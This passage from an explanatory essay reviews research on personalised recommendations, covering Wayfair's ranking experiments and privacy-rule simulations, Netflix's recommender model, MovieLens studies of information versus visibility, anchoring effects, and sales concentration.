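(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |a| is the length of a. With lists of only two numbers, (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a similarity of 1, while (2, 1) and (1, −2) have a similarity of 0. In the paper's illustration, two white chairs of similar design score 0.94, and a white chair and a blue chair of different designs score 0.45. More than half of the dining chairs had at least one near-twin, with a similarity of 0.92 or higher. Niche products are those whose closest match is still not very close.

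This is a sensible way to find unusual designs, and it doesn't depend on past sales. But it captures only appearance. A chair with an ordinary shape could be niche because it suits people with bad backs, and an odd-looking chair could be very popular.

A bigger problem is that the main result for "niche" sellers doesn't use the measure directly. Korganbekova and Zuber instead used the number of products a brand carries as a proxy for how niche it is, because a typical product from a brand in the smallest fifth closely resembled 34 others, compared with 151 for a brand in the largest fifth. The increases of 30 to 87 per cent are therefore results for brands with few products, some of which sell ordinary ones. The slides' 2.2 per cent increase for mid-niche sellers is more direct evidence on niche products, and it is about the same as the increase in Wayfair's total revenue.

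### Simulating browser privacy rules

The experiment removed personalisation completely. Privacy rules in web browsers are less drastic, because a shop can still personalise but can no longer recognise some visitors. Wayfair recognised about 38 per cent of dining chair shoppers because they logged in, and another 38 per cent through cookies, small files that a website stores in the visitor's browser. It did not recognise the rest.

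Apple's Safari browser deletes many of a site's own cookies after seven days without a visit. The median gap between visits to Wayfair's dining chairs was eight days, so Wayfair would often fail to recognise a returning shopper. Google planned to block third-party cookies, which work across different websites, in its Chrome browser from 2024. Wayfair used these cookies to recognise people who arrived by clicking on its display adverts on other sites, and these visits made up 26 per cent of its traffic.

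To estimate the effect of each rule, Korganbekova and Zuber altered the data. For Safari, they split a shopper's history wherever she had stayed away for more than seven days and treated the parts as different people. For Chrome, they removed the identities of people who had arrived from display adverts in that browser. They then retrained Wayfair's algorithm on the altered data and had it produce new rankings. With only seven days of history, the number of clicked products that the algorithm would have recommended fell by nearly half. Models with 60, 90 and 180 days of history performed about equally well when they could make enough recommendations, so the oldest data added little.

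The last step was to simulate how people would shop from the new rankings, using a structural model that Korganbekova and Zuber had fitted to real browsing. At each point, a simulated shopper can scroll down, click on a product she has seen, buy one she has clicked on, or leave. She gives each visible product a score:

score = expected value + allowance for uncertainty − cost of clicking

If the consumer expects to find something better further down the page, even allowing for the effort of scrolling, she scrolls. Otherwise, she clicks on the product with the highest score, unless buying or leaving looks better.

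Clicking reveals what the product is really worth to her, and she then revises what she expects of similar ones:

new expectation = old expectation + weight × (value found − value expected)

The weight is larger when two products are more alike. Suppose she expects a wooden chair to be worth 40 and finds from the reviews that it is worth 20. Her expectation for another wooden chair, with a weight of 0.6, falls from 38 to 26, while her expectation for a leather chair, with a weight of 0, stays the same. A model without this learning would exaggerate the damage from bad rankings, because real shoppers can use what they learn to search more efficiently.

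The search costs in the simulation come from clicking and scrolling. The table shows the results. Small sellers are those around the bottom tenth by past revenue, and large sellers are those around the top tenth.

| | Full data, compared with bestsellers | Safari rule, compared with full data | Chrome rule, compared with full data | Probabilistic recognition, compared with full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
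| Consumer surplus per purchase | +$8.9 | −$4.78 | −$6.98 | −$3.06 |
| Small sellers' revenue | +10.2% | −5.6% | −8.6% | −2.3% |
| Large sellers' revenue | +0.2% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.1% |
| Platform revenue | +2.2% | −1.2% | −1.9% | −0.8% |
| Platform profit | +1.3% | −0.2% | −0.4% | −0.1% |

Surplus per purchase fell from $25.3 with full data to about $20 under the Safari rule and $18 under the Chrome rule. The introduction to the December 2024 version of the paper gives the $18 and the 8.6 per cent loss for small sellers as results for the Safari rule, but the full results show that they are for the Chrome rule. The June version, also by Korganbekova and Zuber, has the correct Safari figures in the corresponding passage.

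The paper's conclusion also calls the $25 a gain from personalisation. The same results give a surplus of $16.4 under bestseller rankings, so the gain is $8.9. The losses look more serious against that smaller figure. The Safari rule removes over half of what personalisation adds for consumers, and the Chrome rule removes more than three-quarters, although the Chrome comparison is only approximate because its model uses a different sample of shoppers. Small sellers would keep about 4 of their 10 percentage points under the Safari rule and less than 1 under the Chrome rule.

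Shoppers with high search costs lose the most. Under the Safari rule, those with above-median search costs lose $8.51 and the others lose $1.06. Price-sensitive shoppers with high search costs do especially badly under the Chrome rule, because the algorithm no longer has the data to identify them as price-sensitive. It ranks expensive chairs near the top, and many of these shoppers leave without buying.

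### How far to trust the simulation

Shriver (2024), in *Discussion of Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, says that welfare losses of 20 to 30 per cent "seem large" and asks whether they come from the data or from modelling choices such as the cost of scrolling. The gap between shoppers with high and low search costs lends this worry some support, because it shows that the results depend strongly on that part of the model.

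Another reason for caution is that the simulated effect on purchases is several times larger than the experimental one. In the simulation, full personalisation increases the probability of a purchase by 12 per cent compared with bestseller rankings. In the experiment, it increased the odds by 1.4 per cent for dining chair shoppers and by 1.8 per cent for people with a browsing history. The simulated shoppers were people whom Wayfair recognised through cookies, so a somewhat larger effect is reasonable, but not one this large. If the model exaggerates the effect on purchases, it may well exaggerate the effect on consumer surplus too, so the ordering of the results is more believable than the dollar amounts.

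For about a month in spring 2020, Chrome blocked many of the cookies that Wayfair used to recognise people arriving from adverts. Compared with other browsers, the share of Chrome users that Wayfair recognised fell by 3.2 percentage points, and revenue fell by about 3 per cent. This observed loss is a partial check on the simulated loss of 1.9 per cent, which is of a similar order. But the change coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic, so the comparison is reliable only if shoppers using different browsers reacted to the pandemic in the same way.

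Prices did not respond to personalisation in either part of the study. Wayfair's records have one daily price for each product, so a price change during the experiment would have reached both groups. In the simulation, Korganbekova and Zuber left out sellers' decisions, arguing that sellers see only their total traffic and can't tell how much comes from personalisation. That is reasonable for the short run. But a seller can notice that a price increase loses fewer customers than it used to, even without knowing why. The algorithm Wayfair uses to turn wholesale costs into retail prices can also detect this change. The $8.9 gain therefore assumes that prices don't rise when personalisation gives consumers better matches.

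The two browser rules also turned out differently from the simulation. Korganbekova and Zuber found no clear fall in Wayfair's recognition of Safari users when Apple introduced its restrictions in 2019, though Apple has tightened them since 2022. In July 2024, Google gave up its plan to block third-party cookies in Chrome. According to CookieYes, a company that sells cookie-consent software, Google also retired the Privacy Sandbox, the set of replacements it had been developing, in October 2025. The larger losses in the table, including the 8.6 per cent for small sellers, therefore come from simulating a rule that Chrome never applied as planned. If Chrome had applied it, more shoppers might have chosen to log in, which the simulation doesn't allow for.

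### Recognising people without cookies

Korganbekova and Zuber propose an algorithm to help shops recover some of what such rules take away. It uses a device's internet address and browsing patterns to infer which known customer is probably using the device. The shop then ranks products according to that customer's history.

They report that the algorithm recovers up to 56 per cent of the loss to consumers and up to 73 per cent of the loss to small sellers. Both figures compare it with the Chrome rule. Consumers lose $3.06 under the algorithm instead of $6.98, and small sellers lose 2.34 per cent instead of 8.59. But the Safari rule is the fairer comparison, because its simulation and the algorithm's both used the model fitted to cookie-recognised shoppers. Compared with the Safari rule, the algorithm recovers 36 per cent of the loss to consumers and 59 per cent of the loss to small sellers.

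It also works by defeating the purpose of the browser rule. Shriver points out that a highly accurate algorithm of this kind leaves people with no effective privacy. A shopper whose browser deletes cookies may have wanted the shop to forget her, and the simulation doesn't account for that preference.

### A retailer's weight on profit

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov study a large online retailer that introduced personalised rankings in a randomised experiment. As at Wayfair, the alternative was a bestseller list, and people who saw personalised rankings bought more. Donnelly and his colleagues also asked whether the retailer was using the rankings to promote its more profitable products.

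Retailers rarely publish the formula behind their rankings, so they inferred the retailer's objective from a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks products. The logic is easiest to see if we imagine that the retailer gives each product a score:

ranking score = expected value to the shopper + λ × profit from the sale

λ is the weight on profit. If λ were zero, profit would not affect the order. If two lamps suit a shopper equally well and the more profitable one consistently appears higher, λ is positive. It is hard to estimate how well each lamp suits her, but the randomised change in rankings helps, much as Expedia's random ordering helped Kaye.

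They found that the retailer gave some weight to profit in its personalised rankings, but that these rankings still "substantially increase consumer surplus" compared with bestseller rankings. They suggest that retailers may limit how much they favour profit in order to keep customers and grow in the long run.

This is compatible with Korganbekova and Zuber's result that buyers in the personalised group did not bring Wayfair clearly higher profits. A weight on profit means that the rankings favour profitable products more than shoppers' tastes alone would justify. Korganbekova and Zuber compare personalised rankings with a bestseller list, which already favours products with high markups. Personalisation could therefore move people towards less profitable products on average and still give some weight to profit.

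Donnelly and his colleagues found that personalisation makes people search more, although people at Wayfair scrolled through fewer products when rankings were personalised. "Search" here probably means clicking on a product to learn more about it, as it does in many economic models, whereas scrolling only brings more products into view. Personalisation can therefore increase clicks while reducing scrolling. For example, a shopper might scroll past 100 chairs on a bestseller page and click on three, then scroll past 30 on a personalised page and click on five because more of them appeal to her.

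The Wayfair results are compatible with this but don't confirm it. They show no change in the share of people who clicked on anything, but more than nine in ten dining chair shoppers did so anyway, so an increase in clicks per person could easily go unnoticed. The slides offer slight evidence that people in the personalised group examined products more closely, since they looked at 0.7 per cent more images and 0.4 per cent more reviews on product pages while spending 1.1 per cent less time searching overall.

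The two studies may not be independent evidence that personalised rankings help consumers, because both may well describe Wayfair. The published abstract of *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* does not name the retailer, but both studies describe a large online retailer that tested personalised rankings against bestsellers in a large randomised experiment. Morozov works at Northwestern University, where Korganbekova wrote her paper, and she thanks him in it. The experiments may be separate, since one introduced personalisation and the other switched it off, but the customers, sellers and algorithm could still overlap. It is safer to assume that both studies describe one company, which leaves open whether a shop with different products or a different algorithm would get the same result.

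## How a recommendation changes what a person chooses

The experiments at Alibaba and Wayfair measured how much more people buy when a site personalises what it shows them. They don't explain why people choose differently, and whether people gain depends partly on the reason. Suppose a streaming service puts a Danish thriller at the top of a viewer's home page and she watches it. The recommendation could have worked in four ways:

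- It made the film visible to someone who didn't know the service had it.
- It gave her information. She had noticed the film before, but took its place under "Top picks for you" as a sign that she would like it.
- It reached someone likely to respond. Most people would have scrolled past the film, but she loves crime dramas.
- It changed what she wanted, so that she now values the film more than she would have if she had judged it for herself.

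She watches the film in all four cases, so viewing figures alone can't distinguish them, and more than one can happen at once. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) add in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* that recommendations make a site easier to navigate, which saves effort even for someone who knows what she wants.

### Estimating the effect at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay a monthly fee rather than a price for each title, so economists can't use prices to learn how much subscribers value a film. Zielnicki and colleagues used what people watched instead. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees and the sixth was a paid contractor. Their data cover about 2 million active users in the United States over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 films and series.

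In their model, a user chooses one title each day or watches nothing. Each title has a score for each user:

score = fit with her tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it

The fit comes from multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the title, as in matrix factorisation. The user's list depends on what she has already watched, so it changes as she watches more. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the home page: on the large banner at the top, among the 25 titles in the top-left corner, or among the top 100. The scores then determine what she is likely to watch:

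chance of watching a title = e^score / (1 + the sum of e^score over all titles)

The 1 stands for watching nothing. Adding 0.7 to a title's score roughly doubles its odds, because e^0.7 is about 2.

The extra viewing that a recommendation causes is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers and might have watched them anyway. However, Netflix randomly varies some recommendations to learn how people respond to different titles, so two users with the same history can see different recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute the resulting difference in viewing to the recommendations. This works only if they have accounted for all the information about each user that the algorithm used.

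The researchers checked the model with a five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix showed more titles of one kind, such as films or scripted shows, and fewer of the others. The researchers then measured what percentage of the viewing lost by the titles shown less often moved to each other title, which economists call a diversion ratio. If the titles shown less often lost 100 viewings and another title gained 5 of them, the diversion ratio for that title was 5 per cent. The model had learned only from users outside the eight groups, but it predicted these ratios fairly well. A version in which recommendations only made people consider a title did worse, which suggests that recommendations do more than make titles visible.

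Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate three simpler ways of choosing recommendations. The table gives the change in engagement, which here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Recommendations | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

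A subscriber who now watches something on 100 days would do so on 88 if the service recommended the most popular titles to everyone. With matrix factorisation, a personalisation method available a decade ago, the figure would be 96, so the older method provides two-thirds of the gain from personalisation. The true share may be higher, because the simulation used a basic, untuned version of the method.

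The experiment is only a partial check on these numbers. It changed people's recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, whereas a popularity list would replace most of the page. At Wayfair, for example, the simulation showed a much larger effect on purchases than the experiment did. On the other hand, Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low. The bonus in their model reflects users' trust in Netflix's current recommendations, and users would probably trust worse recommendations less.

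Personalisation may matter more at Netflix than at Wayfair, because someone who opens Netflix may have nothing particular in mind, while a Wayfair shopper has told the site she wants, say, dining chairs.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

People who see a recommendation for a title are far more likely to watch it than the average user who doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this gap into three parts:

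- *Selection* (51.3 per cent of the gap): Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them.
- *Exposure* (6.8 per cent): a recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch.
- *Targeting* (41.9 per cent): the recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses than on an average user.

To get a sense of the sizes, take a title that an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching on a given day without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues report that recommending a title to an average user roughly triples this chance. The three percentages then imply the following:

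| Chance of watching, per 1,000 users | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users to whom Netflix recommends the title | 16 | 30 |

The gap between 1 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000 is 29. Selection accounts for 15 of this, because the chosen users would have had a 16 in 1,000 chance without the recommendation. The recommendation adds the other 14. It would have added 2 for an average user, which is the exposure effect, and the remaining 12 are the targeting effect. These figures are averages over very different titles, so they give only a rough picture of any one title.

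On these figures, slightly over half of the viewing by people who saw the recommendation would have happened without it. A company that credited its recommender with all of this viewing would therefore claim about twice the true effect. That effect is still large, and most of it depends on showing each title to the right people. The three parts of the gap were nearly equal with matrix factorisation, whereas exposure accounted for almost all of it with random recommendations.

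The model gives a title in a particular place the same bonus for every user, so it can't show that Netflix's "targeting" finds the people who are easiest to persuade. The effect differs between users only because their tastes and alternatives differ. A bonus that doubles a title's odds raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 2 in 1,000, but a 20 in 1,000 chance to about 39 in 1,000. In the model, a recommendation therefore adds far more viewing among people who already liked that sort of title.

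The 41.9 per cent depends on this assumption, which may be realistic. But devoted fans of a series might look for the new season even if Netflix didn't recommend it, so the recommendation would affect them less than the model implies. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it tested how viewing moves between titles, not which users respond most.

Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Each has a sizeable but specific audience, many of whom might not find it on their own. A title that nearly everyone likes gains little from targeting, and Zielnicki and colleagues suggest that some titles may appeal to too few people for the algorithm to target them effectively. Children's titles also gained more than others, and series gained slightly more than films.

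The split doesn't measure how much users gain, as the researchers acknowledge. Nor does the small exposure effect show that visibility is unimportant. A crime fan may respond strongly to a recommended thriller only because she hadn't known it existed, and the model would count most of her response as targeting. To separate visibility from information, researchers need to show people a title without recommending it.

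### Separating information from visibility on MovieLens

Researchers at the University of Minnesota run MovieLens, a free website that predicts how its users will rate films. It doesn't stream films or earn money from them, so it has no commercial reason to recommend one over another. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues ran an experiment there for about six months in 2021, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022). Guy Aridor also worked on the Netflix study.

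The experiment randomised films instead of people. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with neighbouring predictions. They assigned the three films in each set at random to three groups. The site neither asked about nor recommended films in the control group. It asked the user about films in the second group but never recommended them, and did both for films in the third. Because films in a set had similar predicted ratings, differences in viewing should come from how the site treated them.

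When a user visited the site, a survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films and asked, for each one she hadn't seen, what rating she expected to give it and how sure she was. She then went to the home page, where eight "top picks" came from the third group. The survey made her think about a film without suggesting that she would like it, so the researchers could measure the effect of visibility alone.

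The main results cover 1,006 users. The table shows the share of films they watched, counted in two ways. It includes only sets in which at least one film appeared in a survey or recommendation.

| What the site did with the film | Strict count | Any new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Asked about it | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Asked about it and recommended it | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The strict count includes a film only if the user had previously said she hadn't seen it, or gave a recent date for watching it. By that count, asking about a film had a small effect and recommending it had a much larger one. When any new rating counts as a viewing, the two effects are nearly equal, so the conclusion that visibility alone does little depends on using the strict count. The strict count is more believable because the survey also collected ratings for films that people had seen long before, and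 being asked about one of these could lead someone to rate it without watching it again.

The recommended films also appeared on the home page, where a user could see the predicted rating and click through to a trailer and synopsis. The survey showed only a title and poster, with no link. A film could also stay among the top picks until the user next completed the survey. Because recommendations made films more visible as well as giving users more information about them, some of the difference between the second and third groups probably comes from visibility.

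The survey answers, which are a more direct test, show that people were more likely to watch films they expected to like and less likely to watch those they were unsure about. The chance of watching rose by about 1 percentage point with each extra star of expected rating, and was about 3 points lower at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest.

On average, however, a recommendation did not clearly change how sure people were about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It had an effect only on people who had been very uncertain about the film. Even for the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the expected rating moved about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction. If changes of this size affect viewing as the survey answers suggest, they would raise the chance of watching by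 about 0.1 percentage points, whereas recommendations raised it by 1.8 points.

Information could still be the main explanation. Aridor and colleagues could measure a change in beliefs only when the person still hadn't watched the film by her next survey, so the comparison left out anyone whom the recommendation quickly convinced. Since recommendations led people to watch only about two more films in every hundred, a few large changes of mind would be enough to produce the whole effect. The evidence is compatible with this explanation but doesn't demonstrate it.

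People's behaviour on the site supports the information explanation better. A recommendation raised the chance that someone would open a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 per cent, while asking about the film had no effect. People who opened the page became more certain, and their expectations moved about 0.2 stars closer to the prediction. Recommendations may therefore work mostly by prompting people to find out more, and less by persuading them directly. This matters for consumers because someone who reads the synopsis and watches the trailer can still decide against the film.

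*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the paper, again finds that information has a stronger influence than visibility, particularly on less experienced consumers. That fits the result on uncertainty, since newcomers presumably know less about the films. The experiment may understate how much information matters to ordinary viewers, because every participant had already rated more than 100 films. But the participants also liked MovieLens enough to keep using it, and about a third of those invited took part. Sceptical customers of a commercial site might take less notice of its recommendations.

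### Ratings that change what people want

In the MovieLens experiment, information helps people predict how much they will enjoy a film. A recommendation might also affect how much they enjoy it, or how much they think they enjoyed it. Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang tested this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

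Slides titled *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems* describe the first experiment. Participants rated 105 television shows to provide data for a recommender system. They then all watched the same episode of one show and received a rating for it, which the researchers had set at either 4.5 or 1.5 stars regardless of the participants' tastes. After watching, they gave the episode their own rating.

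The predicted rating people saw influenced the rating they gave. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. In a further experiment, the effect was proportional to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't simply copying any number they saw.

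A rating costs nothing to give, so the same researchers next examined how much people would pay for digital songs. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments. In the first, participants saw randomly assigned ratings. In the second, they saw real predictions to which the researchers had added errors. In the third, they had to listen to a sample of each song before saying what they would pay.

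Readers can use the paper's appendix to compare the rating people saw with the rating the algorithm actually predicted from their tastes. The amounts are apparently in cents.

| Experiment | One more star shown | One more star truly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| Predictions with added errors | +2.2 | +8.8 |
| After listening to a sample | +2.0 | +8.5 |

In the first experiment, a meaningless star raised what people would pay by more than half as much as a real difference in taste did, and in the other two by about a quarter as much. Each extra star shown raised what people would pay by roughly 18, 13 and 10 per cent in the three experiments respectively.

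Honest mistakes could have the same effect as manipulation. The algorithm was the most accurate of six the researchers tried, but its predictions were still typically off by about 0.78 stars. An error of that size would change what someone would pay by roughly 8 to 14 per cent.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable for people whom the researchers had misled. If a system that has studied your taste in music predicts that you will love a song, it probably makes sense to be willing to pay more for it. This explanation works best for songs that people hadn't heard. It works less well for the third experiment, in which people had just listened to a sample and the effect was almost as large as in the second. It works worst for television, since someone who has just watched an episode already knows whether she enjoyed it.

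Even so, we can't be sure that the higher number made anyone enjoy the episode more. A viewer who thought it was fairly good may not know whether that means three stars or four, and she could use the displayed rating to decide. That would change her answer but not her enjoyment. Willingness to pay is better evidence, but many people have only a vague idea of what a song is worth to them, too.

These experiments all come from one group of researchers. The more recent *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), by other researchers, tests a related effect but does not replicate their work. Participants chose between three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom of a recommender's ranking for them. Slanting the accompanying written explanations changed which films they chose. Participants didn't watch the films during the experiment, so it doesn't show that the wording changes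 enjoyment.

The MovieLens results give some reason to doubt that anchoring is as strong on a real website as in the laboratory. Recommended films there came with a predicted rating, but users' expectations did not, on average, move clearly towards it. The laboratory participants answered soon after seeing a number, while MovieLens users answered on a later visit, on a page that left out the prediction. Anchoring may fade quickly, or may need the number to be in view. A shop can keep the number in view until the customer pays, but many shops recommend products only by placing them prominently, without a personal rating, so the results for displayed ratings may not apply to them.

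Where anchoring does occur, it also biases the data that recommenders learn from. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) uses the term "preference pollution" for recommendations influencing the ratings people give afterwards. If viewers shift their ratings towards the system's prediction, the prediction will look more accurate than it was. The company may then conclude that its algorithm is good at finding what people like, when the ratings partly reflect the algorithm's own influence.

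### What a purchase reveals about the buyer's gain

Economists usually treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer gained. If she paid 95 cents for a song, it must have been worth at least 95 cents to her. This reasoning fails if a recommendation changed what she was willing to pay.

Suppose a listener would pay 90 cents for a song if she judged it for herself. The shop shows her a rating one star higher than its actual prediction. This raises what she would pay by 10 per cent, to 99 cents, and she buys the song for 95. She gains 4 cents if the song is worth 99 cents to her and loses 5 if it is worth 90, but the shop's records are the same in either case.

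Which figure is right depends on why her valuation changed. If the rating had told her something true about the song, the higher figure would be right, because she would know better what she was buying. If it misled her, she will be disappointed and the lower figure is right. A high rating might also make her listen more carefully and enjoy the song more. In that case she does get 99 cents of value, although a different rating would have led her to enjoy a different song. Demand formation at Alibaba raises a similar problem. Someone who searches for storage boxes after seeing some on the home page may have remembered a real need, or may have acquired a want she would have been fine without.

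If a recommendation inflates a buyer's valuation of a song by 9 cents, she will pay at most 9 cents more than the song is worth to her, so that is the most she can lose, apart from time spent shopping. People who would have bought the song anyway lose nothing if the price stays the same. The same percentages matter more for expensive products. In the simulation of Wayfair's rankings, personalisation increased consumer surplus by $8.9 per purchase. A change of only 2.5 per cent in what people would pay for a $350 dining chair is about as large. There is no direct evidence that a high position on Wayfair's page inflates valuations, but even a small effect would matter to estimates of consumer surplus.

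Targeting is also difficult because the people who respond most to a recommendation aren't always those who gain most from it. A customer may respond readily because the product suits her unusually well, or because she finds it hard to resist buying things. An algorithm trained only on purchases has no basis for treating these two customers differently.

The main reply to these worries is that people seem content with what they buy. If recommendations worked mainly by briefly inflating how much people value a product, customers would regret their purchases and return more of them. At Wayfair, people returned fewer of the products chosen for them and bought again slightly more often. Decisions to keep a product or buy again also involve real money, unlike star ratings.

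This is decent evidence that people did not feel much regret. It is weaker evidence that they gained, partly because the effects were small. If a recommendation permanently changes what someone thinks of a product, she will also have no reason to return it. The television experiments make this hard to dismiss, because people's ratings were affected even after they had watched the episode.

Researchers can learn more by finding out what people expect before they see a recommendation. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) argues that such data are important for judging whether recommendations succeed, and describes a procedure that collected them on MovieLens for more than a year. Researchers can then compare what someone expected with the rating she gave after watching. In the 2021 experiment, the two were equal on average, so the films users chose didn't systematically disappoint them. Anchoring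 may still affect the later rating, but the earlier expectation gives researchers a baseline that the recommendation hasn't influenced.

Another approach is to judge people's choices by an outside standard. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study which found that recommendations made people's decisions worse, measured by how often they chose the products experts considered best. But expert opinion is a poor standard where tastes differ, because a buyer who picks an unusual lamp she will love may count as having made a mistake.

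Money is a better standard if researchers can design a task in which a product's only value is the money it earns. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, did this with quizzes about celebrities. Participants in an online experiment could take a fixed payment or choose one of two quizzes that paid them for correct answers. The quizzes stood in for products, and a participant's earnings measured how well her choice had suited her. A recommendation could influence which quiz she took but not how much she was paid for each correct answer.

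In one version of the experiment, one of the two quizzes was easier for everyone. Showing the average star rating from earlier participants raised earnings because it steered people towards the easier quiz. In the other version, people under 30 tended to do better on one quiz and people over 50 on the other. Average ratings had no effect on earnings there because they combined the opinions of two groups suited to different quizzes. A bestseller list has the same weakness where tastes differ.

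Personalised recommendations did raise earnings in the second version. A simple algorithm predicted each person's earnings from their age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, then recommended the quiz with the higher predicted earnings. Showing ratings separately for each age group worked about as well. So personalisation can make people better off when the measure is earnings rather than their choices or opinions, although the researchers had deliberately created a market in which the two groups needed different things.

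The algorithm persuaded more people to take a quiz, but among those who took the right one for their age group, people who had seen its recommendations earned less than people who had seen ratings by age. Bohren and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's training data, which covered only people who had chosen to take a quiz without any recommendation. These people were probably better at quizzes than those who had preferred the fixed payment, so the algorithm would have overestimated how well everyone else would do. An online shop whose algorithm learns only from its buyers could make the same mistake, and the extra purchases would look like a success in its sales figures.

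## Whether recommenders spread sales to niche products or concentrate them

An algorithm trained on past purchases has the most data on products that already sell well. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have disagreed about how this affects sales of other products. Some expect recommenders to lead people away from the hits and towards products they would not otherwise have found, while others expect the hits to sell even more.

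### The long-tail argument

A shop's sales usually fall steeply from a few hits to a long tail of products that each sell very little. A bookshop stocks only the most popular titles because shelf space is expensive, but an online shop can stock nearly all of them. If 100 hits sell 1,000 copies each and 100,000 obscure titles sell one copy each, the tail sells as many copies as the hits.

People can buy from the tail only if they can find what they want there. The writer Chris Anderson, who popularised the idea in his book *The Long Tail*, thought recommenders would solve this problem. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) quotes his view that the main effect of recommenders is to move people from hits they know to unfamiliar niche products.

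In economic theory, a recommender can shift sales to niche products by lowering search costs. In the desk-lamp example, the bestseller left the buyer 8 better off, and the less common lamp left her 17 better off when a recommender showed it to her. If finding that lamp herself took 11 in effort instead of 1, it would leave her only 7 better off, and she would buy the bestseller.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Jeffrey Hu and their co-authors found some support for this when they compared a clothing retailer's website with its paper catalogue. Holding the range of products fixed, they found that sales were less concentrated online. But the website differed from the catalogue in several ways, including its search tools. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) also points out that the retailer did not use collaborative filtering, the method at the centre of the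 dispute. The comparison supports the idea that easier searching shifts sales towards niche products, but it is weak evidence about the effect of recommenders.

### How a popular product becomes more popular

Fleder and Hosanagar's model has two products and a group of shoppers with similar tastes, who buy one after another. Some shoppers choose for themselves and the rest buy whatever the shop recommends. The shop recommends whichever product the group has bought more of so far, and picks at random when the two are tied.

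Suppose that 70 in 100 shoppers would choose lamp A without a recommendation, and that half of all shoppers follow the recommendation. Once A is ahead, the shop recommends it. Of the next 100 shoppers, the 50 who follow the recommendation buy A, and so do 35 of the 50 who ignore it. A now gets 85 sales instead of 70, so it stays ahead and the shop keeps recommending it.

B can also become the bestseller. If a few early shoppers happen to buy B, the shop recommends it. Of every 100 shoppers after that, the 50 who follow the recommendation buy B, and so do 15 of the others. These 65 sales keep B ahead, although only 30 shoppers in 100 would have chosen it unaided. In this example, this happens about 27 per cent of the time.

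The outcome depends on how strong the shoppers' own preference is and how many of them follow the recommendation:

| Would choose A unaided | Follow the recommendation | A's final share if A gets ahead | A's final share if B gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 93% | B can't stay ahead |
| 70% | 50% | 85% | 35% |
| 60% | 25% | 70% | 45% |
| 55% | 75% | 89% | 14% |

In the third row, a lucky start for B makes the market more even, with a split of 45 to 55 instead of 60 to 40. But this has only about a 19 per cent chance of happening in the model, and for most combinations of the two percentages, concentration rises on average.

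The model covers only one group of similar shoppers, but personalisation can recommend different products to different groups. Suppose a second group of the same size has the opposite tastes, with 70 in 100 preferring B. If each group gets its own recommendation and its favourite gets ahead, A takes 85 per cent of sales in the first group and 15 per cent in the second. Purchases within each group become more uniform, but the market as a whole is still split evenly. A single bestseller list for both groups would have recommended the same lamp to everyone and given it 75 per cent of all sales.

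Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a larger market, with 50 shoppers, 50 products and the kinds of recommenders real shops use. The shoppers began by knowing most of the mainstream products and a few close to their own tastes. A recommendation told a shopper about a product and made her more likely to buy it on that occasion. Common designs still increased the concentration of sales. Some shops deliberately give popular products less weight in recommendations because customers already know about them, but in the simulation even this was not always enough to spread sales.

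### More variety for each person and less for the market

A recommender can introduce each viewer to new films and still concentrate sales across the market on fewer titles. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post about Fleder and Hosanagar's work, was written for readers who find this hard to believe because they have discovered dozens of films through Netflix.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give a simple example. Four people each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D. The Gini index rises from 0, meaning equal sales, to 0.5.

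A recommender can also reduce the variety each person hears without changing market shares. If two people each split their listening evenly between comedy and crime, and a recommender leads one to listen only to comedy and the other only to crime, both hear less variety than before, but comedy and crime still have half the market each.

### A retailer's test against no recommendations

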